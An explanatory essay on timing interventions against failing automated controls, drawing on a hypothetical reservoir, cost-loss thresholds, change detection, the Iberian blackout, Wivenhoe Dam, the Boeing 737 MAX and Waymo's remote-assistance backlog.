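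EPRI counted more than 100 manual switching actions that morning. Staff disconnected some reactors and reconnected them less than ten minutes later, and they switched one in the south six times in three hours. This looks like the overcorrection that delay produces, though the record doesn't prove it. The voltage was swinging for other reasons, and each action may have made sense when someone ordered it. The record does show that a correction for low voltage was still in force when high voltage became the danger.

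#### Why load shedding did not stop the collapse

*Load shedding* means deliberately disconnecting some customers to save the rest of the grid. Automatic load shedding starts when the grid's frequency falls, which normally means generators are supplying less power than customers are using. Disconnecting some customers brings demand back into balance with supply.

In Spain and Portugal, the automatic load shedding worked as designed, but frequency was the wrong thing to measure because it fell only after high voltage had disconnected more than 2,000 MW of generation. Cutting demand also did nothing to lower the voltage. EPRI warns that load shedding can worsen high voltage, since lines carry less power when customers disconnect, though it doesn't claim to have established this for the Iberian case. Red Eléctrica (2025) likewise says that the defence systems activated as planned but could not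 isolate an incident of this kind.

According to Power Magazine, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade in the panel's simulations. A faster version of the same scheme would not have solved the problem. Neither would more *inertia*, the resistance of heavy spinning machines to changes in frequency, which did not keep the peninsula synchronized with the rest of Europe in the simulations.

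Some details may never be certain. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that owners could not supply fault records for some of the generators that disconnected, and that poorly synchronised clocks make the exact order of events hard to establish.

### Counting the harm done while the correction takes effect

Water below the crest does no damage, so at the reservoir the correction only has to finish before the water reaches the crest. Other harms build up from the start. Suppose the learned controller opens the gates too far and the release floods 20 homes an hour (another invented figure). Nobody has to warn the town before closing the gates, so the response takes one hour instead of two, and another 20 homes flood during that hour. If water already in the river keeps spreading for half an hour afterwards, it floods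 10 more.

An operator who has promised that no such failure will flood more than 50 homes must therefore intervene by the time 20 have flooded. Waiting until the count reaches 50 would mean 80 flooded homes. The limit has to cover four amounts:

harm before the trip point + harm during the response + harm after it + harm from the correction itself ≤ limit

Engineers should use the full sum, including the harm from the correction, when they design the system and can still choose an earlier trip point or a faster correction. Using it during a storm could discourage staff from making a correction. By then, staff can't undo the flooding that has already happened, so the only sensible comparison is between what will happen if they act and what will happen if they don't.

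Some official measures leave out short periods of harm. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog post, reproduces the part of the final report that classifies the events of the Iberian blackout. The voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal value for 16 seconds. European rules record a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so this did not count as one, even though the high voltage helped to disconnect the generators. The oscillations beforehand did not count as violations either, though the rules did put the blackout itself in the most serious class. A time threshold keeps harmless spikes out of the statistics and suits damage that builds up slowly, such as overheating. But a 30-second limit did not protect against the high voltage in this case, because some generators disconnected the instant the voltage passed their setting.

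The yearly risk should include harm during the response as well. The target for the reservoir's most exposed resident, a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of death, was used up by storms in which the protective function fails. Suppose that even a successful intervention, with its sudden release of water, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing her. The controller fails in a dangerous storm once in 100 years, so successful interventions add a yearly risk of:

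0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

Her total risk is twice the target, and a more reliable protective function would not reduce the added half. To reduce it, the operator would have to warn people better or intervene early enough to release the water more slowly.

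## How should acting too early be weighed against acting too late?

Releasing water too readily also puts people at risk. If each sudden release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing the most exposed resident, a very low trip point that causes one needless release every ten years adds 1 in 10,000 to her yearly risk of death. That equals the entire British limit for the public. Even if the low trip point eliminated her 1 in 100,000 risk from overtopping, it would add ten times the risk it removed.

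The lowest threshold for intervening is not always the safest, because intervention can itself cause harm. Process plants are most dangerous while they are starting up or shutting down, so a needless shutdown creates a hazard. When utilities cut power to prevent wildfires, they may endanger people who depend on electric ventilators.

### When is an intervention worth its cost?

Let p be the probability of harm if nobody intervenes, C the cost of intervening, and L the loss that intervening would avert. Doing nothing costs p × L on average, while intervening costs C whether or not the harm was coming. Intervening is cheaper when p × L is greater than C, which gives a rule:

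intervene when p > C ÷ L

Suppose releasing water from a dam causes 1 unit of damage but prevents 200 units if the dam would otherwise overtop. The operator should then release water once the probability of overtopping exceeds 0.5%. Just above that threshold, releasing water is the right decision even though about 199 out of 200 releases will turn out to have been unnecessary.

Weather forecasters have long used this rule. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) illustrates it with Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, answering the boy's cry costs $60. A wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to 90% of his alarms could be false.

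C and L have to be in the same unit, which may require using a value of a statistical life, and C has to include any deaths the release causes. L has to allow for interventions that fail. If a release works nine times in ten, it averts 180 units on average and the threshold rises to 0.56%. The limit on individual risk still applies separately to the people whom needless releases endanger.

### Why a late decision needs a higher probability

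A release prevents less loss as the flood gets closer. If delay halves the loss it can prevent, from 200 units to 100, the probability of overtopping needed to justify it rises from 0.5% to 1%. Suppose the probability is 0.8% throughout. An early release causes 1 unit of loss and prevents 1.6 on average. A late one still causes 1 unit but prevents only 0.8 on average, so the operator should no longer make it.

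Hesitating for long enough therefore loses a gain of 0.6, and the operator could then defend doing nothing because acting is no longer justified. Operators should apply the rule when a release can still avert the most harm, and later reviewers should ask what the operator knew at that time.

Waiting can be worthwhile if it brings information. Suppose the operator will know for certain whether the dam is going to overtop by the time a release has lost half its value. If the probability of overtopping is 0.8%, the expected loss from waiting is 0.008 × (1 + 100), or 0.81 units, compared with 1 unit for acting now. At 2%, the expected loss from waiting rises to 2.02 units. The two options are equal at just under 1%. Real gauges never give certainty, so they justify less waiting than this. An operator who wants to wait should be able to say which reading would change the decision and when it will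 arrive.

### Detecting a failure in noisy readings

To use the rule, the operator needs evidence that the controller has failed, and one odd reading may only be a wave. Statisticians call the problem of spotting such a change as soon as possible *quickest change detection*. The best-known method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page devised. For each reading, a program calculates how much more likely that reading would be if the controller had failed than if it were working. The logarithm of this ratio is the evidence, which is negative when the reading looks normal. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives the procedure in a form that needs only one stored number:

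new score = old score + evidence from the new reading, or zero if that is negative

The alarm sounds when the score reaches a set level. Without the reset to zero, months of normal readings would build up a large negative score, which a real failure would have to cancel before it could set off the alarm.

A higher alarm level means fewer false alarms but slower detection. Gary Lorden formalized this trade-off in 1971. The operator chooses the shortest acceptable average time between false alarms, then looks for the procedure with the shortest average delay in the worst case. The worst case covers both when the failure starts and what the earlier readings were. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an article on Lorden's work, explains that he needed it because no procedure has the shortest average delay for every starting time. Lorden proved that Page's method comes close to the best possible delay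 when false alarms are rare. According to the survey *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), George Moustakides later proved that Page's method is exactly the best by Lorden's measure.

When false alarms are rare, the delay is roughly:

delay in readings ≈ ln(readings between false alarms) ÷ average evidence per reading

In this formula, ln is the natural logarithm, and the unit of evidence is the *nat*. A reading that carries 0.9 nats is about 2.5 times as likely after a failure as before it. Suppose the reservoir's gauge takes one reading a minute, and each carries 0.9 nats on average once the controller has failed. A year has 525,600 minutes, and the natural logarithm of 525,600 is about 13.2. Dividing 13.2 by 0.9 gives a delay of about 15 minutes, the time allowed for detection in the example.

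| One false alarm every | Approximate delay | Rise in the water during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 8.1 minutes | 7 cm |
| Month | 11.9 minutes | 10 cm |
| Year | 14.6 minutes | 12 cm |
| 10 years | 17.2 minutes | 14 cm |
| 100 years | 19.8 minutes | 16 cm |

Reducing false alarms from one a year to one every ten years adds only about 2.6 minutes of delay, or 2 cm of water. The operator should almost certainly accept that, since the example leaves three hours to spare.

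All these figures are approximate. The formula becomes accurate only as false alarms become very rare, and some failures will take longer than the average to detect. The formula also assumes that engineers know what the readings look like after a failure and that errors in successive readings are independent, which would not be true in a steady wind across the lake.

A faint failure takes much longer to detect. If each reading carried only 0.09 nats, detection would take nearly two and a half hours with one false alarm a year. The whole response would then take 4 hours 11 minutes of the five hours available, and cutting false alarms tenfold would add another 26 minutes. An attacker could deliberately make a failure faint. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) analyses this problem.

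Better software can't avoid this trade-off. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives the same formula for the shortest delay any procedure can achieve when false alarms are rare. To detect a failure sooner without more false alarms, the operator has to collect more evidence per minute. A second gauge with independent errors would double that rate and halve the delay.

### Needless trips from faulty equipment

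A protective function can also trip because one of its own parts has failed. Engineers often control this by installing several gauges and deciding how many must agree before it trips. Suppose each gauge misses 1 in 100 real demands, gives a false trip once in ten years, and fails independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Chance of missing a real demand | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One gauge | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 years |
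| Two gauges, either can trip | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10 years |
| Two gauges, both must agree | About 1 in 50 | Only if both give false readings at once |
| Three gauges, two must agree | About 1 in 3,400 | Only if two give false readings at once |

Compared with a single gauge, letting either of two gauges trip the system greatly reduces missed demands, where the system fails to trip when it should, but doubles false trips. Requiring both gauges to agree greatly reduces false trips but doubles missed demands. Three gauges reduce both kinds of error compared with one, which is why many plants pay for the third. Safety integrity levels cover only missed demands, so an operator has to set a separate limit for false trips.

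### What an alarm means when failures are rare

At the reservoir, the controller fails in a dangerous storm about once in 100 years. If the detector gives one false alarm a year, about 1% of its alarms will be real. With a threshold of 0.5%, the operator should still act on an alarm. If delay has already raised the threshold to 1%, acting and waiting are about equally justified. If false alarms are cut to one every ten years, about 9% of alarms will be real, well above either threshold.

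These odds depend on the weather. The controller fails in one dangerous storm out of ten, while the chance of a false alarm on any one day is 1 in 365. If a dangerous storm lasts a day, an alarm during it is about 97% likely to be real. An alarm on a dry day is almost certainly false. Staff should therefore consider the weather when deciding how to respond to an alarm, and false alarms in dry months are a poor reason to ignore one in a storm.

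An operator may not need the alarm in a dangerous storm, because the 10% chance of failure is already 20 times the 0.5% threshold. If staff can recognise such a storm in advance, and a release would avert the harm, they should start the release without waiting for evidence that the controller has failed. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, notes that a forecast is most valuable when the ratio of cost to loss equals the event's normal frequency. If the ratio is far below that frequency, the user should nearly always take precautions, and if it is far above, hardly ever. In both cases a warning seldom changes the decision.

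### Earthquake early warning

Earthquake early warning systems must make this choice in seconds. They use the first seismic waves to estimate an earthquake's size and location, predict the shaking at each place, and send an alert wherever that prediction exceeds a threshold. Nobody has time to approve the alert. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) examines how well such a system could perform if the earthquake's final size and extent were known the moment the earthquake began.

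Even that system would make many mistakes, because actual shaking typically differs from the prediction by a factor of about two. The researchers simulated 10 million earthquakes across California and compared the predicted shaking with the actual shaking for a user who suffers damage when shaking exceeds 20% of the acceleration due to gravity.

| Alert if the probability of damage is at least | Predicted shaking at that point | Damaging earthquakes with an alert | Alerts that are false |
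|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48.6% g | 2% | 6% |
| 50% | 20% g | 28% | 31% |
| 10% | 8.2% g | 73% | 70% |
| 5% | 6.4% g | About 84% | 79% |

The 84% is calculated from the published savings. The obvious policy of alerting when predicted shaking reaches the damaging level misses 72% of damaging earthquakes. Small earthquakes are so much more common than large ones that most damaging shaking comes from the few small ones that produce unexpectedly strong shaking. Only 0.051% of the simulated earthquakes had predicted shaking above 20% g.

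Minson and colleagues also found that, for a user whose damage would cost 100 times as much as the precaution, an alert threshold of 50% would save 28% of the avoidable loss, and a threshold of 5% would save 80%. The cost rule would set the threshold at 1%. For most people, the precaution is to get under a desk, which takes little effort. A printing firm that loses $200 by stopping its presses to avoid $1,000 of damage could save only 80% of its loss, even with perfect alerts. A nuclear plant may gain nothing, because an emergency shutdown costs more than $250 million.

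Lower thresholds also tend to give more warning time, because the system can send an alert before a growing earthquake looks dangerous. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* replayed the February 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye through warning software. With the threshold set at weak or light shaking, places that later had strong to severe shaking would have had up to 20 or 30 seconds of warning.

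Practice has been more conservative than these results would support. According to Minson and colleagues, Japan's rule in 2019 was to alert a whole district if the predicted shaking anywhere in it exceeded level 4 on the Japanese scale, roughly 10% to 20% g. For someone who suffers damage at 20% g, that threshold is well above the best one in the simulations, although alerting the whole district also warns people in places where the prediction is lower. The simulations did not include the risk that people may stop responding to alerts, which is a possible reason for caution.

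### When false alarms cost trust

Roulston and Smith changed the cost rule to allow for this. In their model, the share of people who act on a warning falls as false alarms become more common. In the simplest version, warnings issued at a probability of 60% or more get a 60% response, and warnings issued at 10% or more get a 10% response. If protection costs almost nothing and forecasts of every probability are equally common, the loss averted is proportional to:

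threshold × (1 − threshold²)

This is highest at a threshold of 1/√3, or about 58%, which is close to the 60% that the UK Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather. The ordinary cost rule, by contrast, would put the threshold near zero.

That version assumes a public with little patience for false alarms. When false alarms put people off only mildly and a precaution costs 1% of the loss, the best threshold was about 30%, which is 30 times what the ordinary rule gives. Raising the threshold to that level cut the average cost by more than half. But a dam failure is closer to the case where confident forecasts were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms. Raising the threshold then saved less than 5%, because people ignored all but near-certain warnings, and those hardly ever came.

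Roulston and Smith assumed a link between false alarms and trust, but they describe the actual relationship as poorly understood. The effect could even go the other way. Minson and colleagues suggest that false earthquake alerts might serve as drills.

Lost trust is a reason to raise the threshold only for actions that depend on people's cooperation, since repeated alarms don't affect how well a gate motor works. At the reservoir, the operator could check gauges and call in staff at a very low probability, and sound the sirens only at a higher one. But the town needs 60 minutes' warning before a release, so sounding the sirens too late also delays opening the gates. A message that explains the odds ("one in ten of these warnings ends in a release") might preserve trust better than a long silence, though the model doesn't test this.

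### Wivenhoe Dam, January 2011

Wivenhoe Dam stores drinking water for Brisbane, Australia, and holds back floods. In January 2011, its engineers had to decide how much water to release before a storm whose size they didn't know. They used computer models but made the decisions themselves, without a learned controller.

The lake's normal full level was 67.0 m. Above 75.7 m, sections of a secondary spillway were designed to start washing away, which would release water that nobody could control. At 80 m the dam could fail. The operating manual had four strategies. While the engineers expected the lake to stay below 68.5 m, the first strategy kept releases low so that rural bridges stayed open. The second was a transition to the third, which protected the city. If the engineers expected the lake to pass 74 m, the fourth strategy gave the dam's survival priority over everything else and set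 no limit on releases.

Releasing early would have cut off rural communities and could have wasted drinking water if the rain fell elsewhere. About half the river's catchment lies below the dam, so released water could also add to flooding from the tributaries there. Waiting risked having to release much more water later, on top of that same flooding.

The engineers opened the first gate on the afternoon of 7 January, letting out 50 cubic metres a second. Jerrard (2012), in *Advice of John Jerrard QC concerning examination of material*, sets out what followed:

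| Time | Lake level | Release, cubic metres a second |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January, 10 pm | 68.26 m | 403 |
| 9 January, 7 pm | 69.24 m | 1,428 |
| 11 January, 8 am | 73.70 m | 2,753 |
| 11 January, 7 pm | 74.97 m | 7,500 |

The engineers adopted the fourth strategy on the morning of 11 January, knowing that it would flood parts of Brisbane. The lake stopped rising 73 cm below the level at which the secondary spillway would have started to wash away. Five official forecasts between 8 and 11 January had badly underestimated the rain. The engineers told the inquiry that they rarely used forecasts to choose a strategy, because they thought forecasts were unreliable.

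#### What the inquiry found

The Queensland Floods Commission of Inquiry reported in March 2012 that the engineers had breached the manual on 8 and 9 January. But it also called the manual "ambiguous, unclear and difficult to use", and experts gave evidence that the engineers had reduced the flood by nearly as much as the manual allowed, as the Mail & Guardian reported. The case study *Wivenhoe Dam (Australia, 2011)* estimates that Wivenhoe and a smaller dam upstream reduced the flood depth in Brisbane by 1.5 to 3 m. It attributes none of the deaths in that season's floods to how staff operated the dams.

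The inquiry asked the state's Crime and Misconduct Commission to investigate whether three engineers had misrepresented their decisions afterwards. The commission cleared them because the manual's flowchart contradicted its definition of the second strategy, and this could explain the engineers' inconsistent accounts.

#### Two opposed rulings

In *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019), a class action involving about 6,870 flood victims, the Supreme Court of New South Wales found the engineers operating a dam negligent. The judge held that the manual required them to use rainfall forecasts, and that their failure to do so was systemic rather than a mistake made under pressure. He accepted a simulation in which earlier releases of water would have kept the lead plaintiff's shop dry. Releases from the dam made up 39% to 51% of the peak flow at a gauge just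 upstream of the city.

Two of the three defendants, the state of Queensland and the water company SunWater, agreed to pay A$440 million. The third, the dam's owner Seqwater, appealed and won. The New South Wales Court of Appeal based its decision on two points in *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021). First, Queensland law makes a public authority liable only if no such authority could properly consider its conduct reasonable, which is much harder to prove than ordinary negligence. Second, the trial judge had read the manual as requiring engineers to predict the lake's level as if they would release no water. The appeal judges held that engineers could take releases into account, so the findings against them for 6 to 9 January, which relied on the trial judge's reading, failed. The flood victims later lost in the High Court, according to Green Career's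 *Court rejects dam appeal*.

A prediction that leaves out future releases passes 68.5 m or 74 m sooner, so the engineers would have to change strategy earlier. A prediction that includes them is more accurate, but it can make the situation look safe by counting releases that nobody has made yet. A manual should specify which prediction to use, so that the choice isn't left to an engineer during a storm or a judge ten years later.

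The appeal court agreed with the trial judge that the engineers had to take forecasts into account. It held that Seqwater was not legally liable, without deciding that the releases came at the best time. The cost rule also weakens the engineers' objection to forecasts. Suppose an early release would have cost A$5 million in closed bridges and lost water, and averted A$250 million of flood damage (both figures are invented). The threshold would be 2%, and even a poor forecast can raise the probability of a severe flood above that. A better argument for waiting was that the rain might fall downstream of the dam, where an early release could have added to the flood.

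Queensland later compared alternative ways to operate the two dams and asked the public about them. According to the Queensland Government's *Flood mitigation studies and dam reviews*, a new release strategy went into the manual in November 2014.

### Should irreversible losses get extra weight?

Some people argue that an operator should act even earlier than the cost rule suggests when the loss would be permanent. The best-known version of this argument is the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle suits a learned controller because nobody can estimate well how likely it is to fail in an unfamiliar storm.

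Economists have a related argument that doesn't depend on unknown probabilities. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that if one choice is irreversible and better information will come later, keeping the other choice open has a value of its own. An operator can close a gate half an hour after finding that a release was needless, but can't undo the overtopping of a dam. The cost rule can account for this irreversibility if L includes the years without water or flood protection after the dam is lost. If that doubled L from 200 units to 400, the threshold would fall from 0.5% to 0.25%.

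The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict precautionary principle forbids every option, because doing nothing and intervening both carry risks. At the reservoir, it would forbid keeping the gates shut because the dam might overtop, and it would forbid a release because someone downstream might drown, which is just as irreversible as losing the dam. If an operator treated the loss of the dam as infinitely bad, any possibility of overtopping would justify a release, so the reservoir would have to stay empty and the town would have no water.

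Defenders of the precautionary principle can reply that it should apply only where one side's loss is catastrophic and the other's is limited and recoverable. With that restriction it is a sound guide, but the operator has to check whether each action meets the restriction. Handing the gates from the learned controller to a tested fallback does little harm, and staff can reverse it within minutes, so the principle supports doing it on slight evidence. A large release of water can kill people and waste water that a city may need in the next drought. Before making one, the operator should have to show that the probability of harm exceeds C ÷ L, with those losses counted in C.

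## When is a human fast enough to be the one who intervenes?

Staff at the reservoir need 30 minutes to notice that the controller has failed and decide what to do. Every extra 12 minutes lowers the latest trip point by 0.1 m. If the decision took 75 minutes instead of 15, staff would have to start at 100.5 m rather than 101.0 m. That would still be workable because the reservoir's normal maximum level is 99.5 m. If a danger developed in ten minutes, the same delay would make a human response too late.

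A person's response has four steps, which Akintoye and Harrow call detect, understand, decide and act. Understanding is the hardest to plan for. A rising gauge reading at the dam could mean the controller has failed, a gate has jammed, the gauge is wrong, or the controller is rightly holding water back in a storm. Each needs a different response, so staff who skip this step to save time may make things worse.

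### How much time should designers allow?

The average response time is the wrong figure to plan with, because the slow responses are the ones that let the dam overtop. Suppose the 15 minutes allowed for the decision is only the time by which half the staff would have decided (the other times are invented too):

| Share of staff who have decided | Time after detection | Latest trip point |
|---|---|---|
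| 50% | 15 minutes | 101.0 m |
| 90% | 27 minutes | 100.9 m |
| 99% | 75 minutes | 100.5 m |

The dam's operator would have to allow its staff at least 27 minutes to decide if it wanted to count them as a protection layer that works nine times in ten. That figure accounts only for late decisions, and some decisions made in time will still be wrong.

Industry guidance provides this kind of allowance by recommending 20 to 30 minutes for safety alarms. *Early initiation of safety systems*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, similarly recommends that engineered systems keep a plant within safe limits for about 30 minutes after instruments first indicate the need for protection. Staff may act within that time, and the guide considers such early actions, but the design shouldn't rely on staff to start, adjust or switch off a protective action.

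At the reservoir, staff detect the failure 15 minutes after the trip point. If the operator assumed that no one would make a decision for another 30 minutes, the response would take 2 hours 15 minutes and the latest trip point would fall by about 12 cm. The rule has little downside there, but on the xylene column that Akintoye and Harrow simulated, it would mean automatic protection for all three faults.

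Assuming that a person needs half an hour to respond can be too pessimistic for a familiar problem. Grid staff in NERC's 2008 survey usually corrected ordinary drift over a limit within a few minutes, but they were watching a known limit and handled such drift regularly. Even then, the slowest correction took more than four times the average time.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The 737 MAX had larger engines that tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, a surface on the tail. Engineers wrote the rules MCAS followed rather than training it on data. It relied on one sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Pilots could reverse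 each movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would act again five seconds later if the sensor reading was still too high.

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement, correct it immediately and, if it continued, follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes flipping two cutout switches. According to ThePrint, the company allowed one second to recognise the failure and three more to react. Some accounts mention only three seconds, probably because they leave out the second allowed for recognition.

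| Response | Time |
|---|---|
| Boeing's assumption | 4 seconds |
| A Boeing test pilot in a simulator, 2012 | More than 10 seconds |
| Both Lion Air crews who faced the fault, first response | About 8 seconds |
| The crew on the day before the first crash, to stop MCAS | 3 minutes 40 seconds |
| The first officer on the flight that crashed, to find the right checklist | 4 minutes |

NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training* reports the eight-second figure from the Indonesian investigation, and AVweb's *Lion Air* describes the search for the checklist. The simulator result is in the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote. The test pilot judged the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing noted the result in at least six internal documents. No rule required it to tell the Federal Aviation Administration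 (FAA), which certified the aircraft, and Boeing could find no record of having done so.

Two crews faced the same fault a day apart, and both took about eight seconds to respond instead of four. The first crew landed safely, so the evidence doesn't support blaming the fatal crashes on the slower response. On the flight that crashed, MCAS moved the stabilizer more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots countered all but the last few movements. They were responding fast enough to each symptom without finding the cause. AirInsight quotes the investigators' finding that the crew reacted to the growing force on the control column rather than to MCAS itself, which made their slower use of the trim switches "understandable".

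#### A test that left out the confusion

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, explains why the simulator tests had not exposed this problem. Boeing timed pilots on an easier task than the accident crews faced, because it moved the stabilizer directly without simulating the failed sensor that would make MCAS move it. Pilots in the simulator saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and watched the nose drop. In the accidents, the bad sensor also set off a *stick shaker*, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed.

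Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* explains that expecting pilots to react within four seconds also helped put an MCAS failure in the "major" class, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Less severe classes have less demanding safety requirements, so this expectation made it easier to accept a design that depended more on the pilots.

After the first crash, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that MCAS and a trained pilot were both "part of the system". Counting a person as a protection layer is fine in principle, but Boeing had not told the pilots that MCAS existed, so it was relying on them to diagnose a failure in equipment they didn't know about.

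Boeing's best defence is that its assumptions followed the FAA's rules and guidance, as the NTSB confirms. The weakness was therefore in the approval process as well as in Boeing. A joint FAA and industry study had reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design.

Telling pilots about the fault did not prevent the second crash. Nine days after the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms and told crews to set the stabilizer trim switches to cutout and leave them there. Four months later, the Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed those switches, and flight recorder data suggest they used them. The cutout stopped the stabilizer from moving further but left it where MCAS had put it, so the crew had to keep pulling on the column to hold the nose up. Shortly before impact, the recorder showed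 electric trim working again, which suggests the switches were back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It said that when manufacturers of the MAX and other airliners assume pilots will respond to a failure immediately and correctly, they should account for every alert that may accompany the failure. The FAA should develop methods for testing such assumptions, add those methods to its certification rules, and require cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first. It should also notify foreign regulators.

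The same test would be useful for the dam's 15-minute decision. The instructor running the drill should make the gauge or controller fail and let all the resulting alarms sound, with the telephones ringing and part of the site without power. If the instructor began by announcing that the controller had failed, the drill would measure only the last two steps.

### One supervisor and many machines

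Even a quick supervisor is too slow if 50 other requests are waiting. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had this problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the cut affected 130,000 customers at one point and that videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

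According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request remote confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed. The delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, had its cars pull over and returned them to its depots in waves.

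That account is credible about the cause, since the company admits a fault in its own procedure, but it doesn't say how many cars stopped or how long they waited. Without those figures, we can't tell from the 7,000 successful crossings how well the system worked. Fortune (2025) quotes a resident who saw five Waymos crowding one intersection, while Waymo said most active trips were completed.

#### Why the delay grows so quickly

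A simple queue shows how a workable arrangement can fail. Suppose one supervisor takes a minute on average to answer a request, and each car asks for help once in ten hours. If requests arrive at random and the time each one needs also varies randomly, the average delay, including the answer itself, is:

delay = time per answer ÷ (1 − share of time the supervisor is busy)

| Cars | Requests per hour | Share of time busy | Average delay |
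|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 15 | 25% | 1 minute 20 seconds |
| 300 | 30 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 450 | 45 | 75% | 4 minutes |
| 540 | 54 | 90% | About 10 minutes |

Going from 450 to 540 cars adds a fifth to the work but more than doubles the delay, because a busy supervisor has little time to catch up. The formula slightly overstates the longer delays because a stopped car sends no new requests.

Suppose a power cut makes each of 300 cars ask for help once every hour of driving. The one supervisor can answer 60 requests an hour, which is as many as 60 moving cars produce. The other 240 cars end up standing still, and each waits about four hours for an answer, even though the supervisor works as fast as before. Keeping nearly all 300 cars moving would take at least five supervisors.

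These numbers are invented, but they show why it is a mistake to plan staff levels from an ordinary day. Average demand is a poor guide to demand when a hazard affects every machine at once. All the machines then depend on the same supervisor, much as a controller and its protective function may depend on a single gauge.

The communication link can fail for the same reason. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the power cut also disabled cellular networks, and robotaxis that lost contact with remote staff could become an obstacle in an earthquake, flood or fire. Waymo attributes these delays to the backlog, so the lost networks may not have caused them. An operator still shouldn't rely on remote approval over a network that an emergency is likely to disable.

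Adding staff may not clear a jam of robotaxis quickly. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff who answer requests in the order they arrive could approve a car that has nowhere to go. They need to see the whole street and choose which car moves first.

Waymo decided to have its cars send staff fewer confirmation requests. It said the checks dated from its cautious early deployment, and that it was giving its cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also gives staff fewer chances to catch a mistake. The change is justified if staff were nearly always approving what the car already planned to do. To find out, Waymo would need to compare the past requests that staff approved with those they refused.

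Staff in grid control rooms face a related problem because they each receive too much information. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, count about 140 primary and backup transmission control centres in the United States, which process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds. They suggest that generative AI could help staff by relating alarms to possible actions, and call for rigorous testing and human oversight. Such a tool could shorten the step that took the 737 crews minutes. But it would save little time if staff had to check each suggestion from scratch, and it would be dangerous if they stopped checking.

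### Skills that staff rarely use

A reliable controller deprives people of the practice they need to take over. The NTSB cites research showing that emergencies are hard to manage partly because pilots get less chance to practise for them than for normal flying. The problem would be worse at the reservoir. Staff who used to work the gates by hand would have practised in every storm, but the controller fails in a dangerous storm only once in 100 years on average. Someone who works a quarter of all shifts for 30 years therefore has only about a 7% chance of ever being on duty for such a failure.

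The operator can treat a drill as a test of the human part of the protection, like the regular test of a gate motor. Suppose that without practice a person loses the ability to run the gates correctly after five years on average. By the approximation used for the motor, a yearly drill leaves about a 1 in 10 chance that the skill is missing when needed, and a drill every three months lowers the chance to about 1 in 40. The comparison is crude because skills fade gradually, whereas a motor fails suddenly. The five years is also a guess, which an operator could replace by recording how performance changes with the time since each person's last drill.

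Staff could also run the gates by hand on days when the water is low. That keeps them familiar with the controls and shows whether the fallback works, at little risk to the town. It doesn't teach them to recognise a failing controller in a storm, so they would still need simulator drills with misleading readings.

### What people catch and what they miss

The strongest argument for keeping a person in charge is that designers can't list every failure. The Lion Air crew on the day before the first crash had never heard of MCAS, yet they stopped it and landed. A third pilot happened to be in the cockpit, and Anchorage Daily News (2019) describes him as apparently crucial. He could think about the problem without having to fly the aircraft. A control room could reproduce that advantage by assigning one person only to diagnose the problem during an emergency.

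But the same fault on the next flight killed everyone on board, and so did a similar one in Ethiopia. Three flights are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but one success in three gives no support for treating the crew as a dependable last defence. People can find an unexpected cause if they have time, but the accidents show that this also depends heavily on who is present and what else is happening.

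A better way to decide who should intervene is to work out how long people actually have to notice, understand and decide:

time left for people = available time − time to carry out the correction

In the reservoir's example storm, the available time is five hours. Warning the town and moving the gates takes 90 minutes, which leaves the staff three and a half hours. If the water rose 1.25 m an hour, they would have exactly the 30 minutes they normally use. At 1.5 m an hour they would have ten minutes, so the same staff would probably be too slow.

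| Time left for people | Example | Who should intervene first |
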